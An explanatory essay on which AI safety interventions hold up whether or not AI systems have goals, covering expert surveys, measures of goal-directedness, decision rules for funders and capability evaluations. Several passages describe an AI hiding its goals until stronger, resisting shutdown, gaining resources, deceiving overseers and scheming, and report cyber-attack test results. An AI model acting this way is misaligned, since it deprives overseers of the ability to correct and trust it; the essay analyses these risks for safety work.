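# AI safety interventions robust to uncertainty about machine agency

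## What do the agentic and non-agentic pictures of AI say?

People in AI safety, the field of research and policy that tries to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, disagree about what an advanced AI system is. Some expect it to be an agent, with aims of its own that may conflict with those of people. Others regard it as software that people use, and expect the danger to come from users, errors and institutions. The two groups still recommend surprisingly similar policies. The "AI 2027" scenario and the essay "AI as Normal Technology" are well-known texts on opposing sides, and their authors have published a joint statement of what they agree on.

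The *agentic picture* is the view that advanced AI systems have, or will have, fairly stable goals of their own and make plans to achieve them. The *non-agentic picture* is the view that AI systems are tools, predictors or role-players without goals of their own, so danger comes from people, errors and institutions. Each term covers a range of related views.

### Goals, plans and the pursuit of power

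*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) gives a full statement of the agentic picture. It describes an agent as a system that observes its environment and acts in it to achieve goals. Developers instil those goals indirectly, by training the system to imitate people or by rewarding it for results they like (reinforcement learning), and either method can leave it with a goal that nobody chose. This can happen because the instruction or reward has a loophole (goal misspecification), or because the system learns a goal that produces the right behaviour throughout training and testing but leads to unintended behaviour in use (goal misgeneralisation).

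The next step in the argument concerns instrumental goals, which are useful for achieving almost any other goal. Even without malice, a system with nearly any goal would have some reason to stay on, because it can achieve nothing once switched off, and to gain resources and knowledge. A system too weak to get its way openly would also have reason to hide its goals and behave well until its position improved. Bengio and colleagues point to commercial and military competition, which favours systems that need less supervision, as a reason people would build such systems.

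Sceptics point to a gap in this argument. The philosopher Dmitri Gallow separates the claim that power would be useful for a wide range of goals from the claim that superintelligent agents will pursue power. The second claim depends on what goals they are likely to have and how consistently they act on them. An agent whose only goal is to finish a spreadsheet by noon has some reason to avoid interruption until then, but little reason to take control of a power grid.

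Experiments have not settled the disagreement between the two pictures. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) graded 19 empirical studies on eight properties that a system might need to escape human control, including strategic deception, self-preservation and the ability to copy itself. Three of the authors independently judged whether each study measured what it set out to measure, covered the whole property and would carry over to real use. The overall grade was "weakly plausible", which describes the strength and direction of the evidence, not a probability. Strategic deception had the broadest support, while the evidence on situational awareness, roughly a system's knowledge of itself and its circumstances, leaned against it. No study scored high on carrying over to real use. The models tested date from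 mid-2025 or earlier, and the review does not overturn the theoretical argument, so someone on either side can read it without changing their mind.

### Tools, predictors, role-players and services

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor present the most developed non-agentic view in "AI as Normal Technology", an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They use the phrase to describe present AI, to predict its foreseeable future and to recommend how to treat it. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so the word doesn't imply that AI is unimportant. Narayanan and Kapoor see AI as a tool that people can and should keep control of, without drastic policy or a technical breakthrough, and they reject the idea that it is an agent in determining its own future. They expect its effects to take decades, because organisations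 change slowly and safety concerns limit its use wherever errors have serious consequences.

*AI as Normal Technology* presents this as a worldview and does not try to prove it. A later guide in the newsletter of the same name remarks that contradictory worldviews can each seem almost tautological to the people who hold them. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the AI Futures Project, the group behind "AI 2027", disputes six specific claims: that advanced AI will spread slowly, that its progress has strict speed limits, that superintelligence is close to meaningless, that control without alignment is enough, that "speculative" risks can be set aside, and that preparation for distant risks can wait. None of the six is that AI lacks goals, though the claim about control comes close. Much of the best-known dispute between the camps is therefore about how fast AI will advance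 and how powerful it will become, and would continue even if the question of agency were settled.

The view of AI as a predictor starts from how developers build language models. A model first learns to continue human-written text. Given a passage in which somebody wants something, it produces what a person with that wish would probably have written next. The role-player version adds that a chatbot's apparent wishes belong to a character that the prompt and training have called up, much as a line in a play belongs to the part and not to the actor. Bengio and colleagues, who are on the other side of the larger argument, accept much of this. They agree that a model trained only to match the distribution of human text is not goal-directed. But they add that companies' further training on instructions and human ratings typically makes it goal-directed, and that people can use even a model without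 that training in a goal-directed way, by writing the goal into its prompt and connecting its output to actions. The remaining disagreement is over whether the later training leaves behind a lasting aim or a habit of playing a certain part.

In his model of Comprehensive AI Services, Eric Drexler suggests that superhuman ability may arrive as a large collection of narrow, task-specific systems, with no single general agent among them. This could be true even if some of the systems pursued goals within their own tasks. The obvious objection is that customers may prefer one system that does a whole job to assembling many that each do part of it, and leading companies are already trying to build general agents.

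### What experts believe

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) investigates how these beliefs are related. Field emailed a survey to 1,090 people with professional or academic experience in machine learning, most of them NeurIPS conference authors, and 111 replied (about 10%). Two thirds of those who gave an occupation were academics. Respondents rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), before and after reading a short passage about AI. The table gives the ratings before the reading for the five statements most relevant here.

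| Statement | Share agreeing | Safety researchers (average) | Academics (average) | Industry (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
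| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

The answers formed two clusters. People who expected AI to remain a tool also tended to think that they could turn it off and that others overstated the risk, which Field calls the "controllable tool" perspective. People who believed that drives for self-preservation emerge in AI tended to be concerned about catastrophe, which Field calls the "uncontrollable agent" perspective. The clusters are loose, because Field linked two beliefs if their correlation was at least 0.25, and at 0.25 one answer accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other. Many people hold some beliefs from each cluster. If everyone answered both questions, at least 14% must have agreed both that future AIs will be tools without goals and that researchers should worry about catastrophe.

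The sample limits what one can conclude, because nine in ten of the people contacted did not answer, and those who did may have had stronger feelings about the subject. The safety researchers came mostly from a single fellowship programme in Cambridge, and their averages are all multiples of one seventh, which suggests that only seven of them responded. In this small sample, they differed from the academics more about control than about agency, by more than a point and a half on whether people can always turn AI off and by about half a point on whether it will have goals.

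### Three questions that share a word

A respondent who agrees that future AIs will be "tools without their own goals or drives" could be making a claim about whether AI products will act without supervision, whether it helps to think of them as wanting something, or what is going on inside them. People arguing about agency often switch between these claims, but the evidence for each is different.

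Whether a product acts autonomously is the easiest question to settle, and some products now plainly do. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) documents 30 widely used products available by the end of 2025. To qualify, a product had to do most of its work independently, pursue a high-level objective through at least three tool calls of its own, change something in the world beyond the conversation, and handle vague instructions. Some went much further. Once a user gives Perplexity's Comet browser a task, it works to the end with little opportunity for the user to intervene. Business users of HubSpot's agent builder configure an agent by hand, and it then runs in the background whenever a new record or event triggers it.

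An *AI agent* in this product sense is a system that carries out many-step tasks with tools and little supervision, whether or not it has goals of its own. Staufer and colleagues explain in a footnote that words such as "pursue" and "choose" are shorthand for computational processes. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) compare seven definitions from computer science, which range from anything that senses and acts on its environment to a system acting "in pursuit of its own agenda". They extract four dimensions that come in degrees: autonomy, efficacy (the power to affect the environment), complexity of goals, and generality. They likewise note that a robot can score well on these and cross a room successfully without having beliefs about the room that resemble a person's. The spread of agent products therefore doesn't refute Narayanan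 and Kapoor, though it does refute the view that AI would only ever answer questions.

Whether ascribing goals to a system helps predict its behavior is a separate question, and discussions of it usually start with the philosopher Daniel Dennett. One can predict what a thing will do from its physics, from what it was designed to do, or by treating it as having beliefs and desires and working out what it would do given them. Dennett called the third method the intentional stance. Most people would predict a chess program this way, because nobody can follow the electrons and few can follow the code, but anyone who knows the game can see that the program will save its queen. On Dennett's account, ascribing beliefs and desires to a system is justified when doing so is useful for prediction.

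*Goal-directedness*, correspondingly, is the degree to which a system's pursuit of some outcome explains or predicts its behaviour. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned this into a number. They take a candidate goal, written as a score for each outcome. For every level of success the system could reach, they construct the most random way of behaving that reaches it, so as to assume nothing beyond the goal itself. Then they ask which of these patterns best predicts what the system really does, and by how much it beats blind guessing. For a single decision the measure is

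max over q of E[log q(d | s) − log(1/n)],

where s is what the system observes, d is what it does, n is the number of options, and q ranges over the constructed patterns.

Their example is a mouse with cheese either to its left or to its right. If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best prediction of its direction has an average log-probability of −0.50, against −0.69 for a coin toss, so it scores the difference, 0.19. A mouse that wanders at random scores zero. One that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options, and so does one that always runs away, because its behaviour depends on the cheese just as reliably.

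The remaining question is whether a system contains states that work as goals, meaning that they persist, steer what it does, and would keep steering it in untested circumstances. Behaviour is a poor guide to this. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) describes artificial agents that only try to keep a wide range of actions and situations open to them. They can perform as well as agents that maximise a reward, though the mechanism is quite different. Some philosophers would deny that there is a further question here, because on their view being an agent consists in being predictable as one, so nothing inside the system could change whether it is an agent. The difference still seems to matter for safety, because changing the prompt may remove an aim that belongs to a role but will not remove one stored in the system.

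### Why behaviour cannot settle the matter alone

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that observation cannot show whether a system has goals unless the observer first makes some assumptions. They start from a standard account on which an agent has a boundary separating it from its surroundings, originates its own actions, has a goal, and adjusts its actions in light of that goal. In their view, applying each condition requires a prior decision by the observer. The difficulty is acute for goals, because any system with outputs can be described as pursuing something. A broken thermostat stuck at 20 degrees can be described as having the goal of setting the room to 20 degrees, and a rock as having the goal of rolling downhill.

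The jokes reflect an old result about inferring rewards from behaviour. If a reward is zero whatever happens, every action is optimal, so no behaviour can rule it out. Inferring a more interesting goal requires an additional principle, such as a preference for simple explanations or for those that assume least. MacDermott and colleagues likewise had to choose the candidate goal, the variables and the principle of maximum randomness before they could calculate the mouse's score.

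Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, direct this objection at that measure in particular. If a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it turns, then whether the mouse counts as seeking the black hole depends on how the modeller sets up the problem. Behaviour may also fit a more specific and a less specific goal equally well, as when a tennis player could want to win or to win by a margin. And if two mice respond to each other, the calculation soon becomes intractable. Looking inside the system does not avoid the difficulty, because a researcher who trains a classifier to recognise goal-directed states from a network's internal activity must first choose which examples to count as goal-directed.

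Abel and colleagues call the choice of frame arbitrary, but they leave open how one should choose, and their argument is philosophical rather than a formal proof. People who agree on a standard can still distinguish between systems. For example, a chess program passes Dennett's test of usefulness and a rock does not. But people who disagree about the standard cannot settle a dispute about AI by pointing at behaviour, which may be part of why the dispute has lasted.

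Bengio and colleagues divide the subject in a more practical way, treating agency as a matter of degree with three components. *Affordances* are the actions a system can take, and so its capacity to change the world. *Goal-directedness* is its tendency to prefer some outcomes to others. *Intelligence* is its ability to acquire knowledge and reason with it. A chess program is goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing, whereas an image classifier trained only to report probabilities has no preferences. The classifier would acquire a sort of preference if its developer gave one category double weight in training. Products in the Agent Index have gained a great deal in affordances and intelligence. Both the agentic and non-agentic pictures are compatible with those gains, but they differ over goal-directedness.

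Bengio and colleagues hold that loss of control requires all three components, so removing any one would prevent most of it. They therefore propose a "Scientist AI" that estimates the probability of answers to questions and has no goals. They concede that it could still cause harm. Someone could ask it how to design a biological weapon, or could use it to build an agent that does have goals, by repeatedly asking what such an agent would do next and then doing it.

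### Four routes to harm

Google DeepMind's safety researchers sort the dangers by what drives them. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, distinguish four areas, which can overlap:

- *Misuse* is people deliberately using an AI system to cause harm, as when a hacker gets its help to attack critical infrastructure.
- *Misalignment*, as they define it, is an AI system knowingly causing harm against the intent of its developer, for example giving answers that convince its human overseers although it knows them to be wrong.
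- *Mistakes* are harms that the system brings about without registering that it will, such as overloading a transmission line that it did not know needed maintenance.
- *Structural risks* arise from the interaction of many people, organisations and AI systems, where no change to a single one of them would have prevented the harm.

Misuse requires a capable system and a person with bad intentions, but the system does not need goals of its own. Its autonomy still matters, because an agent can break into a website directly, while a chatbot can only explain how. Mistakes and structural risks do not require the system to have goals either. For example, ordinary commercial incentives can create danger by leading a company to deploy a poorly tested system because its rivals are about to do the same.

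Among the routes to harm, the two pictures differ only on misalignment, and only in part. Shah and colleagues stretch the word "knowingly" to cover a bias that training has made instinctive. Both camps can use a definition that leaves out knowledge, on which an AI system is misaligned when what its training instilled makes it behave in ways its developers and users did not intend. A model that flatters its users because human raters enjoyed flattery fits this definition, and one can regard it as defective without believing that machines have goals. Scheming, resisting shutdown and seizing resources are different, because they make sense as the conduct of something pursuing an outcome. Even so, a system only playing the part of a schemer might do the same damage as a real one if it had access to the right tools. The two would differ in how long the behaviour lasted and what would correct it.

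Narayanan and Kapoor use a similar list of risks: accidents, arms races, misuse and misalignment. The camps differ in how much weight they give each one. Shah and colleagues focus on misuse and misalignment, arguing that ordinary safety engineering handles mistakes fairly well and that a single developer can do little about structural risks. Someone who holds the non-agentic picture may well think these priorities should be reversed.

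### Six interventions

Six kinds of work attract support from both sides. Capability evaluations test whether a model can do dangerous things, such as carrying out a cyberattack. Interpretability researchers try to explain a model's behaviour from its internal computations. Compute governance uses control over advanced chips and data centres to monitor or limit the building of powerful AI. Weight security protects a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, from theft, because anyone with a copy can run the model. Incident reporting rules require companies to tell an authority when an AI system has caused harm or nearly done so. Shutdown requirements make developers or operators keep a working way to stop a system.

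## What does it mean for an intervention to be robust to uncertainty about agency?

People often recommend these six kinds of work as robust, meaning roughly that they are worth doing whichever picture is right. Policy writers also use the word for other uncertainties about AI. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026), a think-tank report, sorts opinion into three views (AI is overhyped, powerful but normal, or on its way to autonomous power) and recommends policies that hold up across a range of futures. Jackson's *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (2026) argues that a country good at absorbing AI accidents could overtake one that developed advanced AI first, so resilience is a hedge against losing the race.

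Whether an intervention counts as robust depends on which possibilities are considered. Jackson's four main scenarios all assume that advanced AI brings sizeable benefits and vary only the downsides, so they cannot show how well the advice would work if AI brought little benefit. Likewise, an intervention that does well whether or not AI systems are agents may still do badly for a reason unrelated to agency. Robustness also depends on the rule for choosing between options, and the different rules people have in mind when they say "robust" can lead to different choices.

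### The rules, applied to an invented example

Suppose a funder can spend its budget on capability evaluations, on research into detecting hidden goals in AI systems, or on resilience through open release, which means publishing model weights so that defenders everywhere can use them. (Whether open weights make society safer is disputed.) The numbers below are invented. They measure the good each option does on a common scale, where doing nothing scores zero.

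| Option | Payoff if the agentic picture is right | Payoff if the non-agentic picture is right | Worst payoff | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability evaluations | 6 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| Research on hidden goals | 12 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| Resilience through open release | −4 | 10 | −4 | 16 |

The least controversial rule is *dominance*. One option dominates another if it does at least as well on both pictures and better on at least one. Nobody has a good reason to choose a dominated option, but none of these three dominates another, so the rule doesn't help the funder choose among them.

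A *no-regret policy* is one that people expect to help, or at least not to harm, however the disputed question turns out. This test compares each option only with doing nothing. Evaluations and research on hidden goals both pass, and open release fails because of the −4. The name is misleading because a funder might well regret choosing a policy that passes. If a funder chose research on hidden goals and then learned that AI systems have no goals, they would have gained 1 when another option would have gained 10.

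Under *maximin*, associated with the statistician Abraham Wald, the funder chooses the option whose worst payoff is highest. That option is evaluations, which never yield less than 5. Under *minimax regret*, associated with Leonard Savage, the funder chooses the option whose largest regret is smallest. An option's regret on a given picture is the gap between its payoff and the best payoff available on that picture. Evaluations fall 6 short of the best option if the agentic picture is right and 5 short if it is wrong. Their largest regret is therefore 6, which is lower than the largest regret of any other option in the table.

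Awkwardly, adding an option nobody wants can change which option minimax regret ranks first. Suppose a reckless fourth option is worth −30 on the agentic picture and 25 on the non-agentic one. The regret from choosing evaluations then rises to 20 on the non-agentic picture, while the largest regret from open release stays at 16, so open release now ranks first. The reckless option ranks last, with a regret of 42.

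Researchers at RAND developed Robust Decision Making, a method for deep uncertainty, where nobody can defend a particular set of probabilities. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003) presents it as a way to find near-term strategies, often adaptive ones, that hold up across a vast range of futures. *Robust Decision Making (RDM)* (Lempert, 2019) emphasises that the computation is for stress-testing plans, not improving predictions. *Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022) describes an early application to climate policy by Robalino and Lempert, who compared a carbon tax, a subsidy for energy-efficient technology and a combination of the two. They simulated an economy under 1,611 sets of assumptions and measured each policy's regret. The combination could beat the tax alone if people's preferences varied and either the new technologies had increasing returns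 to scale or people learned about them by adopting them.

The method is usually paired with a choice rule called *robust satisficing*, which is to prefer the option that does acceptably well over the widest range of futures. The result depends heavily on what counts as acceptable, and Mogensen and Thorstad find no guidance on where to set that threshold. In the invented example, suppose an option is acceptable if its expected payoff is at least 5. Evaluations then pass at every probability of the agentic picture, while research on hidden goals passes only above about 0.36 and open release only below about 0.36. If the funder raises the threshold to 6, evaluations pass only when the agentic picture is certain, but research on hidden goals still passes at any probability above about 0.45, so the rule now favours that research.

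*Expected value* weights each payoff by its probability. If p is the probability of the agentic picture, the three options are worth:

- evaluations: 6p + 5(1 − p) = 5 + p
- research on hidden goals: 12p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 11p
- open release: −4p + 10(1 − p) = 10 − 14p

Evaluations, which look like a safe compromise under maximin, have the highest expected value only in the fairly narrow range where p is between 1/3 and 0.4. Open release does better below that range, and research on hidden goals does better above it. A funder who maximises expected value should therefore choose open release if they put the agentic picture at 30%, and research on hidden goals if they put it at 45%.

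The stakes also matter. Someone who expects human extinction if the agentic picture is right might multiply every number in that column by ten. Evaluations would still be the best choice under maximin, because their worst payoff would still be 5. Under minimax regret, the funder would switch to research on hidden goals, because its largest regret would still be 9, while that of evaluations would grow to 60. The range of probabilities for the agentic picture at which evaluations have the highest expected value would shrink to between about 5% and 6%. So people who agree on how likely the agentic picture is can still disagree about whether evaluations are the robust choice.

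### Splitting the budget, or waiting

The funder could also divide its money. Karnofsky's *Worldview Diversification* (2016) explains why Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a foundation he co-founded, did this with much larger disagreements. He uses "worldview" for a set of highly debatable beliefs that favour a certain kind of giving. On the foundation's rough figures, a donor who values a year of a hen's life as much as a year of a person's would think campaigns against cages about 10,000 times as cost-effective as malaria nets. A donor who thinks hens don't suffer in a way that matters would think the campaigns worthless. Open Philanthropy put significant resources behind each worldview it found highly plausible, rather than looking for projects that both donors would find tolerable.

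Karnofsky's argument depends on strong uncertainty and sharply diminishing returns. He roughly guesses that ten times the money in a cause such as AI risk would accomplish only twice as much. Suppose there are ten worldviews, and a tenth of the budget achieves five units of good under the best one and one unit under each of the others. Spending the whole budget on the best one achieves 5 × 2 = 10 units, while an even split achieves 5 + 9 = 14. He adds that the argument fails if one worldview offers opportunities that are better by orders of magnitude, and some people who worry about extinction think that theirs does.

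Another of his arguments does not need a common scale. If people with different values negotiated before they knew which of them would be rich, they might agree that whoever ended up with most of the money should spend some of it on each person's favourite cause. This argument fits disagreements about the importance of animals better than disagreements about machine agency, because disagreements about agency are at least partly about facts, and one side could turn out to be mistaken.

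A split can beat a compromise even without diminishing returns. In the invented example, lower the payoffs of evaluations to 4 on both pictures. Among the single options they still win under maximin and minimax regret. Now let the funder put 55% of the budget into research on hidden goals and 45% into open release:

- on the agentic picture, 0.55 × 12 + 0.45 × (−4) = 4.8
- on the non-agentic picture, 0.55 × 1 + 0.45 × 10 = 5.05

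The split is better than evaluations on both pictures, so a funder should prefer it at any value of p. The same is true of any split that gives research on hidden goals between one half and two thirds of the budget. If evaluations have their original payoffs of 6 and 5, no split beats them on both pictures, because research on hidden goals would need at least 62.5% of the budget to match the 6 but could get at most about 56% if the split is also to match the 5. Whether evaluations are a sensible compromise therefore depends on how high their payoffs are, and a funder who compares only single options could miss this.

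The calculation assumes constant returns, so that 55% of the money buys 55% of the benefit, and no interaction between the two projects. The first assumption is doubtful because a developer cannot release 45% of a model. The second is doubtful because open release could undermine the research, since a company that discovers a hidden goal in its model cannot repair copies that other people already hold. Open release could also help the research by letting outsiders study the model more freely. The split's advantage on the agentic picture is only 0.8, which a modest interaction could eliminate. The split also funds a project that does harm if the agentic picture is right. A private foundation may accept this as part of a portfolio that does good overall, but a government might find it hard to explain to voters.

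Another strategy is to keep options open and decide later. Karnofsky mentions this as a benefit of diversification, since a foundation with staff in several fields can expand quickly in whichever one turns out to matter most. If the invented funder could learn which picture was right before spending anything, it would gain 12 or 10, for an expected value of 10 + 2p, which is twice what it expects from evaluations in the original example.

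Waiting for an answer helps only if it arrives before the decision has to be made. The Federation of American Scientists advises policymakers to ask of any proposal whether the evidence will come in time to change course before risks or benefits are locked in. For machine agency that is far from certain, given how little the experiments so far have settled. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, point out that delay is itself harmful in systems where harm can spread quickly. Closing a border does the most good early in an epidemic, when officials know least, and may do little by the time they know more. They recommend early action under rules that regulators can revise. Open release fits this approach poorly because nobody can recall published weights.

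### Direction, priority and design

These rules help to separate three claims that people make when they call an intervention robust.

An intervention is *robust in direction* if it does more good than harm on both pictures. This standard is close to no-regret and fairly easy to meet. In the example, research on hidden goals meets it even though its payoff on the non-agentic picture is only 1, a tenth of the achievable benefit. Many things unrelated to AI, such as better hospitals, would meet it too.

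An intervention is *robust in priority* if it ranks high among the alternatives on both pictures. In the example, evaluations rank second of three on each picture, and whether that is high enough is debatable. The ranking also depends on which alternatives are included. If two more projects were added that both beat evaluations on the non-agentic picture, evaluations would fall to fourth there, even though they would be just as useful as before.

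An intervention is *robust in design* if both pictures call for the same version of it, with the same thresholds, tests and definitions. The example can't show whether evaluations meet this condition, because it gives them a single row. Suppose there are two kinds of evaluation. One looks for models concealing their abilities and has payoffs of 6 and 2, and the other measures how much a model helps an amateur and has payoffs of 3 and 5. No single programme now gets both the 6 and the 5. A 70–30 split between research on hidden goals and open release yields 7.2 and 3.7, which beats the test for concealment on both pictures, and an even split yields 4 and 5.5, which beats the test with amateurs. Evaluations would then be two specialised interventions rather than one robust one, and each would be worse than some mix of research on hidden goals and open release.

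How robust an intervention needs to be depends on the decision. People who disagree about machine agency can sign a statement supporting evaluations if they agree on direction, meaning that evaluations are helpful. A funder with a fixed budget has to consider priority, meaning how evaluations compare with other uses of the money. Those drafting a law on evaluations have to settle the design, because the law must specify what developers test for and what result counts as a failure.

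### Can policymakers do without probabilities?

Narayanan and Kapoor think that governments should not base policy on estimates of the probability of catastrophe. They give their reasons most fully in an earlier essay. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* considers three ways a forecaster might justify an estimate to a sceptic. One is induction from similar past events, as car insurers do for accidents, but no past event resembles human extinction caused by AI. Another is deduction from a trustworthy model. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they understand the physics and have observed thousands of small impacts, but nobody has a comparable model of technological progress and governance.

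That leaves personal judgement, which varies widely. In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in late 2022, the median estimate of the probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among forecasters with strong records on other subjects. The middle half of the AI experts' estimates ranged from 0.25% to 12%. The participants spent months trying to persuade one another, but few changed their minds.

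A forecaster's record on other questions does not help much either, because scoring methods barely penalise people for overestimating rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of everything, and another who knows the same probabilities but never reports one below 1%. Under the logarithmic score, a common measure of accuracy, it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to tell them apart with confidence.

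The Knight First Amendment Institute essay adds that the consequences of each policy are as uncertain as the risk, and that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. It says compromise is unlikely to work, because measures that would help contain a superintelligence can make ordinary dangers worse, and vice versa. It recommends favoring policies that remain helpful, or at least not harmful, if their key assumptions turn out to be wrong. It sorts proposals for resilience into four groups and describes three as "no regret".

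The argument is strong against precise figures for extinction, but it applies less well to the probability that AI systems have, or will have, goals of their own. That question also lacks a good reference class, but it does not concern a rare event, and researchers can run experiments that bear on it, though these have been inconclusive so far. The funder in the invented example also does not need a precise figure, only to know whether p is below 1/3, above 0.4 or in between. A rough judgement could settle that for someone who finds the agentic picture far-fetched or nearly certain. But it could hardly show that p is between 1/3 and 0.4, where evaluations have the highest expected value, so people who are unsure and still favour evaluations must be relying on a rule such as maximin.

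People who refuse to put numbers on probabilities still judge likelihood when they decide which futures to consider. Narayanan and Kapoor note that governments don't worry much about alien invasions. Governments are right not to, because an invasion is very unlikely. Anyone who applied maximin to every conceivable disaster would do little besides prepare for the worst of them.

Mogensen and Thorstad raise a related problem for robust satisficing. To say that a policy does well in most futures, an analyst needs some way of measuring how many futures there are of each kind, and such a measure behaves much like a probability. If the analyst simulates 900 futures in which AI has goals and 100 in which it doesn't, the count already gives more weight to futures in which AI has goals. Mogensen and Thorstad see a possible reply when the analyst is counting probability distributions, because none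 of those need be the uniquely correct one. They find the objection harder to answer when the analyst is counting futures, because exactly one of those will happen.

Narayanan and Kapoor's own recommendations involve judgements of this sort. In their earlier essay, they call for policies that are helpful on balance even if the risk is negligible. A reader asked in a comment whether the policies should also be helpful if the risk is high, and in the later essay they accept a standard that covers both cases. But there they also cautiously recommend, for now, promoting competition through open model releases, and they concede that this might make a superintelligent AI harder to control, so it is not a no-regret policy. Recommending it makes sense if one thinks such an AI is improbable or distant, or expects to be able to change course in time, and these are all beliefs about what is likely.

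They could better defend their view by arguing that the burden of proof falls more heavily on people who want the state to restrict others' freedom. Those people owe the others a justification they could accept, and a contested guess is not one. This argument is about legitimate government, so it does not rely on a hidden probability. It gives a reason to be more suspicious of licences and bans than of public spending on defences. But it offers little help to a foundation choosing between evaluations and interpretability, since neither grant would restrict anyone. Some people would also use the same principle to support restrictions, arguing that a company that releases a dangerous model imposes a risk on others that they could reasonably reject.

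The Federation of American Scientists concludes that policymakers "cannot avoid making assumptions about AI's future trajectory" and should state them openly. To follow this advice, the invented funder would report the payoffs it assumed and the range of p over which its choice would stay the same. A critic could then dispute those assumptions without guessing what they were.

### When even the direction is unknown

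To call a policy no-regret, we must be able to tell whether it will help or harm. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves write that the consequences of AI policies are uncertain "not just in magnitude but also in direction". They use this uncertainty to argue against cost-benefit analysis, but it is equally a problem for the claim that a policy will help whatever happens.

In *Cluelessness*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves argues that some such ignorance is harmless. Helping an old lady across the road delays other people by a few seconds, which affects who meets whom and which children they conceive, and one of those children's descendants could be a dictator. But not helping her could lead to a dictator in the same way. We have no reason to think either outcome is more likely, so the two possibilities cancel out in expectation, and we can decide based on the visible benefit to the old lady. Greaves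 calls this simple cluelessness.

Complex cluelessness arises when there are real reasons to expect the unforeseen consequences of one action to be substantially better than those of another, real reasons to expect the opposite, and no clear way to weigh them. Hilary Greaves's main example is a charity that distributes mosquito nets. The nets prevent children from dying, but they also affect population size, and there are serious arguments both that a larger population would be good and that it would be bad. Foreign funding of health care might also weaken the pressure on governments to provide it. These arguments are not symmetric, so we cannot assume that they cancel out, and the effects they describe could together matter more than the lives that the nets save.

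Work on AI safety can also help or harm. Published evaluations might warn a government in time, but they might also reassure people who ought to be worried, or show a rival company what is possible. Research on hidden goals might make AI systems safer, or might make their developers confident enough to deploy them sooner and more widely. These effects depend on how people and companies react, so they could occur whether or not AI systems are agents. Evaluations might therefore be robust to uncertainty about agency and still do more harm than good.

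We can represent this kind of ignorance with a set of probabilities instead of a single one. Suppose the invented funder will say only that p lies between 0.2 and 0.7. On a permissive rule that Greaves discusses, an option is acceptable unless some alternative has a higher expected value at every probability in the set. All three options in the original example are acceptable on this rule, because each is best somewhere in the range. On a strict rule, an option is acceptable only if no alternative has a higher expected value at any probability in the set. None of the three meets that standard, so neither rule gives the funder much help in choosing among them.

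Greaves also presents the sceptical reply that a rational person just settles on some probabilities, by whatever means, and acts on them. She thinks this reply may ultimately be correct. The funder could then choose easily, but another equally well-informed funder might settle on different probabilities and choose differently. That would disappoint anyone who hoped robustness would make the disagreement about agency irrelevant.

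Inaction has unforeseeable consequences too, so cluelessness does not justify doing nothing. It favours interventions whose effects become visible soon and which people can still change. A regulator that found published test results were giving the public false confidence could change the tests or how it reported them. A developer that discovered a similar mistake after openly releasing a model could do much less about it.

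## Do capability evaluations depend on whether AI has goals?

Many people treat capability evaluations as the cautious choice, as in the invented example. Whether a model has goals matters little to the test itself, which measures what the model can do, but it matters much more to the conclusions people draw from the results, especially when the model does badly.

### How an evaluation works

Testers begin with a threat model, a description of who might cause which harm and how an AI system would contribute. They then build a task that stands in for the harm, since they can't let a model attack a real power company. In the next step, called elicitation, they try to get the model's best performance by giving it suitable tools, good instructions and enough computing time. A model that fails with little computing time may succeed with more. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government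 research body, has a simulated network attack of 32 steps called The Last Ones, and it let some models use up to 100 million tokens on it (a token is a fragment of text that a model reads or writes). Testers or developers then compare the model's score with a threshold.

A developer should commit in advance to taking certain steps if its model crosses the threshold, which is called an if-then commitment. OpenAI has such a threshold for cyberattacks. It classes a model as "Critical" if the model can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when a person gives it only a high-level goal. After preliminary tests of Astra, a model that was then unreleased, OpenAI could not rule out this level, so it stepped up the testing of its safeguards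 and security controls. Some developers have also promised to halt work on a model in certain cases.

The definition mentions a goal, but a person sets that goal, so the definition would apply whether or not the machine has goals of its own.

AISI's hardest cyber test so far is Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. It has stronger security than The Last Ones, an earlier test that simulates a small, weakly defended company. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones, succeeding in only 3 of 10 attempts. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both Astra models compromised Zero Energy without human help in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

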